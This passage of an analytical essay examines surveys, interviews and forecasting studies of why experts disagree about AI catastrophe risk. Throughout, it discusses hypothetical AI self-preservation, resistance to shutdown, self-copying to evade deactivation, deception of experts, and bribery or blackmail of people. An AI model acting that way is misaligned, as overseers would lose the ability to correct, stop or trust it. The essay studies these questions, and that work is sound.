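- Designers will not write an objective that leads to dangerous results.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

LeCun gave Russell close versions of several of these replies. The replies are mostly about which objectives people will choose and what people will do when something goes wrong. None is an objection to the claim that a machine with a bad objective and no supervision would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Seven interviewees also said they would need to know what type of general AI was involved before they could discuss its safety. That is a small number, but they raised the point without being asked about architecture.

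Comparing researchers by specialism gives a rough test of whether the kind of agent matters. Reinforcement-learning researchers build agents that maximise a reward, so they might find the assumed agent more natural than people who work on images or text do. In the alignment discussion, 30% of them never called the argument valid, compared with 57% in computer vision and 58% in language processing. But the difference nearly disappears for the incentives argument, which depends most directly on such an agent, where the figures were 42%, 47% and 45%. With only 11 to 19 people in each group, chance could explain both results.

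Interviewees who thought general AI would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Strictly speaking, their forecast should have made no difference, because both arguments are about what highly intelligent systems would do if they existed. Some interviewees may have been judging whether the danger was real instead of whether the conclusion followed, a confusion the conditional test is meant to avoid.

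The percentages are less reliable than the list of objections. One person did most of the sorting of answers, without a systematic second check, and not everyone was asked every question. Gates wrote that the recruitment emails, which did not mention AI safety, had a very low response rate and that this biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may also be more willing to call an interviewer's argument valid.

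### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies from 42 of Gates's interviews, and reworded them as nine survey statements. He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For seven of the statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed and the average rating in three groups.

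| Statement | Agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
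| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The statement about tools addresses premise 2 more directly than any other item in these surveys. 37% of respondents agreed with the statement, which means they rejected the kind of agent the argument assumes. Some of the other 63% chose the neutral answer, so not all of them accepted that kind of agent.

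Answers about self-preservation are harder to interpret. Field's statement is that the drives will "spontaneously emerge", whereas Omohundro and Russell argue that an agent will protect itself because this helps it achieve a goal. A researcher who accepts the coffee-robot argument could still disagree with the statement because the robot's behaviour isn't spontaneous. Another could agree with the statement because language models imitate people, and people want to survive.

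At least 19% of respondents agreed with two statements that seem to conflict, since 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have had catastrophes in mind that don't involve AGI. One respondent said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk "stems from rogue AI", and pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. That view is closer to Christiano's first scenario than to Bostrom's.

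Field found that answers tended to cluster into two views, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent." People who saw future AI as a tool were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. They also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. People with the second view tended to expect AI to have drives for self-preservation, to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and to know more of the safety literature.

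These patterns support the idea that how people picture AI affects how they judge its risk. If an AI has no goals, turning it off is easy, so it makes sense that the same people would hold both beliefs. But Field found correlations between statements and did not show that the respondents themselves fall into two camps. He linked statements whose correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The average rating of the tool statement was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, which could reflect either two camps or many undecided respondents.

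But the group averages suggest that safety researchers differ from academics more on control and timing than on what kind of machine AI will be. The averages were 1.64 points apart on whether we can always turn AI off and 1.32 on whether AGI is too far away, but only 0.52 apart on whether future AIs will be tools and 0.36 on self-preservation.

However, only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, to the nearest hundredth. Even with so few people, the difference on the off switch is too large to attribute to chance. The two smaller differences could be due to chance, and the true gap on tools could be twice as large as the one measured.

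### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field draws a stronger conclusion, suggesting that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. His abstract misstates the best-known figure supporting this. It says that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

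Some respondents also accepted something like the idea of "instrumental convergence" while hardly knowing the term. Since 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and 63% hardly knew the term, at least 14% must have been in both groups.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. With only 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. The relationship is probably real, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief, which is too little to explain most of the scepticism.

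Familiarity with instrumental convergence was even less clearly linked to the tool view, which holds that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% held this view, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people knew the term that well, and about seven of them held the view. If three more had, the gap would have vanished. The 12-point gap is about 1.1 times its standard error, so one that large would often arise by chance.

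Field's strongest comparison concerns scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. This gap is about three times its standard error.

Safety researchers complicate this comparison, though, because they know these terms from their jobs and may have chosen those jobs because they were already worried. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed with the statement about turning AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, since their average rating was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, and the gap with the 41% shrinks from 26 points to 20, which is slightly less than twice its standard error. A difference may remain without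 the safety researchers, but it is no longer clear.

Gates's interviews, which included hardly any safety researchers, allow a similar comparison. Of the roughly 40 interviewees who had heard of AI alignment, about 25 (63%) called the alignment argument valid at some point. Of the 55 or so who had not heard of it, 30 (slightly less than 55%) did. The gap is in the direction Field would predict, but no larger than its standard error. Over half of the people who first met the argument in the interview accepted it, so being unfamiliar with the subject doesn't by itself make researchers reject the argument.

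Grace and colleagues also report that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of it. But in all these comparisons, concern could just as easily be the cause of familiarity as the result, because people who find an argument alarming have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly.

### What happened when people heard the arguments

Field included an experiment that can separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect.

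If scepticism came mainly from not having encountered the arguments, Russell's excerpt should have had a larger effect than the WIRED article. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, a difference between two readings of less than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale could not be distinguished from chance. The readings also took less than five minutes, which may be too short to change the mind of someone who has worked in machine learning for years.

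A longer presentation did change the views of a different audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Harvard in March 2026 before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who is president of MIRI and wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

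The people who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This result supports part of Field's explanation, since newcomers did become more worried when they heard the case. But familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, so those who knew little had not started out more sceptical, which counts against another part of the explanation. After the event, people with more familiarity had lower estimates on average, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey.

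Neither finding transfers easily to AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares surveyed them on the evening of the talk, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

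One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data and so may understand human goals better. Kestin and Soares suggest that this point may have meant more to people who had thought hard about AI architectures. If so, someone who learns more about the subject could become less worried because they see that the classic argument assumes a different kind of machine. But only two experts changed their answers, so this remains a guess.

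Gates followed up with interviewees five or six months later, and 42 of the 82 who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report one, but Gates did not ask whether people had become more or less worried, so we can't tell whether these sceptics moved towards Gates's view. Twelve people said the interview had led them to do something new in their work.

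To better test whether sceptics dismiss AI risk because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, researchers could give them weeks to study the arguments and then ask them again, as organisers of forecasting studies have done.

### Researchers without a settled objection

Rob Bensinger of MIRI offers a different explanation for why so few machine-learning researchers act on these arguments. He thinks most of them assume by default that things will turn out fine, without being confident that AI will go well, and see no need to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. He says the most common position in the field is not to have thought about it much, or to see some reasons to worry and some reasons not to.

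In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most interviewees had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. The interviewees still gave objections when Gates asked for them, but some may have thought of them on the spot, which would explain why so many called the same argument both valid and invalid.

If Bensinger is right, we should be careful with the survey evidence he cites. Nearly half of the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and he finds it strange that they seem so calm. One reader replied that most of these researchers probably have no stable belief behind the number. The reader argued that they will give a probability when surveyed, but don't consider the possibility of extinction when they normally think about their work, and that many of them distrust abstract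 arguments for dramatic conclusions without direct evidence.

That distrust is an objection to the method, and some of Field's respondents expressed it. When Field asked what they found most implausible in their reading, one answered that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating trends from a few data points. Researchers like these might respond to the conditional test by refusing to speculate about a machine that nobody has built, in which case they would have rejected neither Russell's reasoning nor his agent.

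Bensinger's explanation can't account for every respondent. A quarter of those surveyed in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly zero, which is a very confident answer if they meant it. Others had definite views about the machine. One of Field's respondents wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", and that present language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Bostrom used the same word to argue that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, while this respondent used it to argue that a machine could be intelligent and have no goals of its own. That argument denies premise 2 without challenging Bostrom's thesis.

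## Forecasting tournaments between sceptics and concerned experts

Field's respondents spent less than five minutes on their readings, but forecasting tournaments give people much longer to consider the other side's case. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and gave them an incentive to persuade one another. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts but usually don't specialise in AI.

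The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI, yet months of discussion hardly changed either group's view of the long-term risk.

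By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three standard tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

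Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relationship with how worried forecasters were about 2100, so their track records can't settle the dispute.

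### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a smaller study to find out why the groups disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them.

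The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky, who had introduced the idea of tool AI. For eight weeks, participants debated on a private forum, wrote out reasons for their forecasts, and had a video call every fortnight with a member of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The report uses aliases starting with A to K for sceptics and P to Z for concerned participants.

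The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. One of these three went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason.

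A few sceptics raised their risk estimates in response to the classic argument. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they decided that an AI with no connection to people was more likely than they had first thought. Another raised their estimate after a discussion of instrumental convergence, then lowered it because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

Small shifts in belief like these are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in similar projects whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

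The label "sceptic" also exaggerates the difference in attitude between the two groups. One sceptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another, Blake, reported being concerned about AI despite giving extinction a far lower probability than the other group did.

### Powerful AI without a catastrophe

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so the sceptics' doubts about the risk did not depend on AI staying weak.

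Sceptics did think it more likely that people would develop powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, with a median estimate of 20.4% against the concerned group's 4%. Subtracting these figures from the previous ones leaves a chance of roughly 70% for the sceptics, and 84% for the concerned group, that powerful AI will be in wide use by 2100. But the groups' median estimates that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction differed by a factor of several hundred, at 0.02% for the sceptics and 12% for the concerned group. Nearly all of that difference must come from what the two groups expect to happen after powerful AI arrives.

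Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement between sceptics and concerned experts to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks might take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars. They also argued that AI would need much better robots to gain power over the physical world, and that businesses adopt new technology slowly. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and Quentin pointed out that an AI could bribe or blackmail people instead of using robots.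 James, a sceptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, so at least part of his objection is about timing.

The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to 1,000 years and counted other very bad outcomes as well as extinction. These included a halving of the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The table gives each group's median probability that one of these outcomes will happen.

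| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The medians come from different people, so the columns need not add up to 100%. They suggest that sceptics expect much of the danger to come later. The agreement on the total is weaker evidence about the classic argument than it looks, because the list includes disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI, and those don't require a machine with goals of its own.

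The difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the gap. Sceptics argued that some people would survive almost any attack, at least in remote places. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave a probability of 1%, about ten times the figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned expert gave 32%. The ratio between the groups' medians therefore fell from about 250 at the start of the project to 32.

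The two groups disagreed about premise 5, that people will not correct or stop a dangerous system in time. James thought the experts underestimated how much imperfect guardrails could do, and Hank expected people to shut AI down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient. Teshi, from the concerned group, answered that leading laboratories were already neglecting straightforward precautions. News events changed the concerned group's views most on how society would respond.

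### Goals that would lead to killing everyone

The report's section on "Goals that incentivize killing everyone" comes closest to the dispute over Russell's coffee robot. There, sceptics agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals were much more likely than others.

Gus wrote that a sentient AI might feel anything from benevolence to hatred towards people, and put the chance that it would seek their extinction at 15%. Gus thought it might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Xander, from the concerned group, replied with the familiar argument that an AI doesn't have to hate people to have a use for their atoms.

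Gus counts the goals that include wanting people dead, while Xander counts the goals for which people's deaths would be useful. Premise 4 is about usefulness, so the possibility of a machine that is indifferent to people doesn't refute it. A machine whose goal is to do mathematics could still seek more computers and the electricity to run them.

A better argument, from Blake, was that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, because it would take enormous effort for little benefit. Ash and Dean added that violence is risky and deception uses up resources, so a system that relied on either might do worse at its task. All three can accept that killing people could be useful and still deny that it would be worth the effort, risk and resources. The formal results on power-seeking also leave open how large the incentive is.

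Whether the comparison with cockroaches holds depends partly on the kind of agent. People leave most cockroaches alone because human aims don't require the whole planet. Vincent described an AI whose only goal is to add money to a bank account. It might find people useful for a while, then stop providing for them once they became obsolete. Such a system can always gain more, so it has less reason than people do to leave anything unused.

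Stella argued that limiting the goal would not be enough. A system with a bounded goal can still benefit from protecting itself and gaining resources, and it is hard to write constraints that prevent this. Even if most developers wrote constraints that worked, somebody would eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited goal. Systems that were safe only because they could do little would be unable to stop it. A sceptic who expects most AI to be modest and limited still needs to answer this argument, although people with other defences might stop the system.

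Another sceptic, who has no alias in the report, wrote that vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, but expected it to have values favourable to people, because engineers would train it on human data and build it from earlier AIs that had developed with human values. This sceptic accepts almost all of the classic argument except premise 3, that people will find it hard to give the machine the objectives they want. Stella doubted that training on human data would be enough. A person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal, and a network could likewise imitate people without sharing the processes behind their behaviour. It might then act very differently from people in an unfamiliar situation.

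### Tools, language models and maximisers

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at what sceptics expected instead of catastrophe, using written forecasts and follow-up calls with three of them. One possibility was that AI would remain more "tool"-like than "agent"-like and affect the world much as the internet has. That would contradict premise 2, that the systems will pursue objectives. But sceptics also gave weight to AI agents that people or other AIs keep under control, to agents that share human values, and to a gradual merging of people with machines. They thought a catastrophe would be unlikely even if AI systems did become agents.

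Eve objected most directly to the assumed agent, describing language models as "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis working to their own end". Eve added that training a language model and aligning it had turned out to be the same problem, which also denies premise 3 for these systems. Rosenberg and colleagues list the remark under timing, among arguments that dangerous AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. It also fits there, because someone who thinks today's design is harmless will expect danger only after a new design appears. Gus similarly tied extinction risk to sentience or "independent agency" and doubted that larger models of the existing kind would acquire it.

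Zoe, from the concerned group, agreed that the models of 2023 didn't seem to be doing anything to people. But she thought that adding some machinery for long-term planning and more kinds of sensory input might produce something close to a human mind. So Eve and Zoe could agree about a language model on its own but disagree about what engineers would add to it.

In a forum exchange with Blake, one of the study's moderators relied openly on the classic agent. Blake had asked why an AI that could live for ever would be in a hurry to kill anyone. The moderator replied that a "maximizing agent" would have two reasons to hurry. The universe is expanding, so the resources it can reach shrink every year, and the people who built it might also build a rival. The moderator then conceded that advanced AI might not be a maximising agent at all. Without that assumption, most of the reason for haste disappears,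 because a system that needs only a modest result loses nothing when distant galaxies move out of reach.

In a call with Wesley, from the concerned group, Blake also made the more general objection that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake did not dismiss the individual steps of the argument. Theorems about power-seeking existed by then, but they assume an agent and a set of objectives, and Blake could have doubted that either resembled real AI. Wesley said in the call that the future could go in many ways, very few of which left humans alive.

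Teshi thought this difference ran through the whole debate. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. To use invented numbers, if four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If three things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a risk of 27%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although none of the individual estimates looks extreme. Both methods would give the same answer if people included every route to disaster and allowed for how one failure makes another more likely. In practice, people who list steps to extinction tend to leave out alternative routes, and those who list requirements for survival can leave out ways to recover.

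Gus, a sceptic, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction but put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.5%. The other steps, such as the AI being built by then and succeeding, must have a combined probability of about one in 30. Gus's low estimate therefore comes more from doubts about those steps than from doubts about the AI's goals.

### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the matter in dispute. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, almost all with a deadline of 2030. They asked people how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. From these two answers and each person's current estimate of the risk, they calculated what that person's estimate should be if the event didn't happen.

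A good crux needs to have a fair chance of changing a person's estimate by a meaningful amount. The measure for this is value of information. Call the current estimate of catastrophe *u*, the probability of the event *p*, and the estimates after it happens or fails to happen *u*₁ and *u*₀. Then

value of information = *p* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*u*₀, *u*),

where D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

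D measures how much accuracy someone would expect to lose by keeping the old estimate *b* when the new evidence supports *a*. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and her estimate would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so learning the answer to this question is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen is worth 0.217. The question therefore provides only about 2% of the information she could gain, although it would rank among the concerned group's best.

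The table gives the groups' medians for several of the questions. Each cell lists the probability of the event by 2030, the estimated risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens, and the estimated risk if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1%; 1.00% or 0.10% | 25%; 25% or 22.8% |
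| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5%; 0.20% or 0.12% | 30%; 30% or 17.8% |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5%; 0.22% or 0.10% | 15%; 18% or 21.3% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing convergent sub-goals | 14%; 0.15% or 0.10% | 65%; 21% or 21% |
| AI changes or heavily influences the result of an election on its own initiative | 0.3%; 1.00% or 0.10% | 2%; 20% or 20.9% |
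| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20%; 0.12% or 0.10% | 10%; 20% or 23.8% |

The row on mathematics shows why progress in AI ability alone might not end the argument. The median sceptic thought the mathematical solution in that row was more likely than the median concerned participant did, but neither group expected it to make them much more worried.

Sceptics would respond more to evidence that AI seeks power, but how much more depends on the type of evidence. An AI that interfered in an election without being told to would raise the median estimate tenfold, while four published demonstrations of instrumental convergence would raise it by half. Gus expected papers like these and had already reviewed one. "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic," Gus wrote, meaning that people would react by choosing a different design.

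None of the 37 questions is directly about whether the most capable AI will be a tool or an agent with goals of its own, so the study can't show how much the gap would narrow if the groups agreed on that.

### Blake and Yael

The first question in the table, on dangerous capabilities, was the best for bringing the two groups together. It asks whether METR or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can devise effective strategies for copying itself, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time of the study, tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities.

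Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points after the answer is known, 5.35% less than the original 22.7. Weighting the gaps in the table by the 22.17% chance of a yes gives slightly more, 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points. The results differ because Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then apply it to the original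 gap in points.

On either calculation, one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. Even that reduction depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a yes answer is. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because the two possible changes in Yael's estimate cancel out on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The gap would narrow mainly because Yael became less worried as years passed without the evidence appearing. If the evidence did appear, the gap would widen.

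A yes would hardly change Blake's view, partly because of how the question is worded. It is about what a model can do when evaluators test it. Blake wrote that the probability would be "far, far lower" if the question were about a model doing these things unprompted in the wild. A model could pass the test without any inclination to resist its users, so a yes would be evidence about capability and would leave premise 4 largely untested. James gave further reasons for calm, including that the model might have only weak versions of the abilities and that people would probably respond by working harder on safety.

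A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found the third condition ambiguous. Avoiding deactivation might mean that an AI rents space from several cloud companies and restarts any deleted copy, or it might mean that the AI has to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two people could give different probabilities simply because they were imagining different tasks.

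### How many sceptics would change their minds

Nine of the 11 sceptics would change their estimates if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, two of them by a very large amount. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an undetectable AI "virus" pursuing a hidden goal. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, because a strong result would mean that engineers were on the way to "autonomous, independently agentic networks". Gus had named independent agency as what was missing, so Gus rejected the assumed agent but would become far more worried if something like it appeared.

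The change in the typical sceptic's estimate is less certain. In the report's main results, the median sceptic puts the risk at 1% if the answer to the question is yes, but an appendix lists 0.25%. The lower figure matches the answers to an earlier version of the question, on which participants spent about ten minutes instead of an hour.

Concerned participants would react differently to the same test result. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points. But Ume would cut an estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system powerful enough to do all this, and willing to show it, would most likely be aligned.

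Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was about people like themselves. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would halve their own estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic would not move. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments weren't convincing now, it might not be convincing if they changed their minds.

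### Understanding without agreement

In a survey at the end of the project, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. Sceptics named the difficulty of alignment, the pace of progress and instrumental convergence among the concerned group's arguments. Blake, a sceptic, wrote from the concerned group's perspective that sceptics had offered "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern". The concerned group knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps and distrusted theory without examples.

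These sceptics had read the case for concern, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and argued with safety researchers for two months. They understood the case well enough to restate it, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 points. This counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

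The evidence applies less directly to AI researchers. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the two domain experts came from a tournament whose experts also included people with backgrounds in synthetic biology. A machine-learning researcher who had never encountered the arguments might react differently, especially to claims about how training works. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose the sceptics from people whose estimates had been below 1% in a tournament designed to persuade them, so the group was unlikely to include anyone already convinced by the arguments.

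Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can summarise an argument may not fully understand it. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics. But if a deeper understanding would have changed the sceptics' minds, it must take more than 80 hours to acquire, so unfamiliarity is a less useful explanation of why they disagree.

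### The expert panel in 2026

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

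Superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's importance more than experts had over the previous nine months. On the panel's scale of technological importance, credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The two groups now expect AI to be similarly important, so different forecasts of its impact are a less plausible explanation for any remaining disagreement about catastrophe.

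The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median probability of 62% among experts, and 70% among superforecasters, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters were therefore no less worried than experts about harm on this scale. Most forecasters expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires a machine that resists its owners.

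Forecasts of a much larger disaster, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, depended heavily on how capable AI becomes. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical work. Even assuming that the very capable machine of premise 1 arrives by 2030, the median expert thinks a catastrophe on this scale is unlikely.

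The panel's written reasons mostly concern premise 5. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

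## Whether the behaviour of AI agents has moved the sceptics

Several sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study thought AI might stay more like a tool than an agent. Companies have since deployed language models on a large scale as agents that edit files, spend money and send messages without anyone checking first. These systems aren't fixed-objective agents either, because developers don't specify a single final goal in training, and users supply the immediate goal later in their requests. If the model also has lasting aims of its own, they are a by-product of training, and researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

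### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

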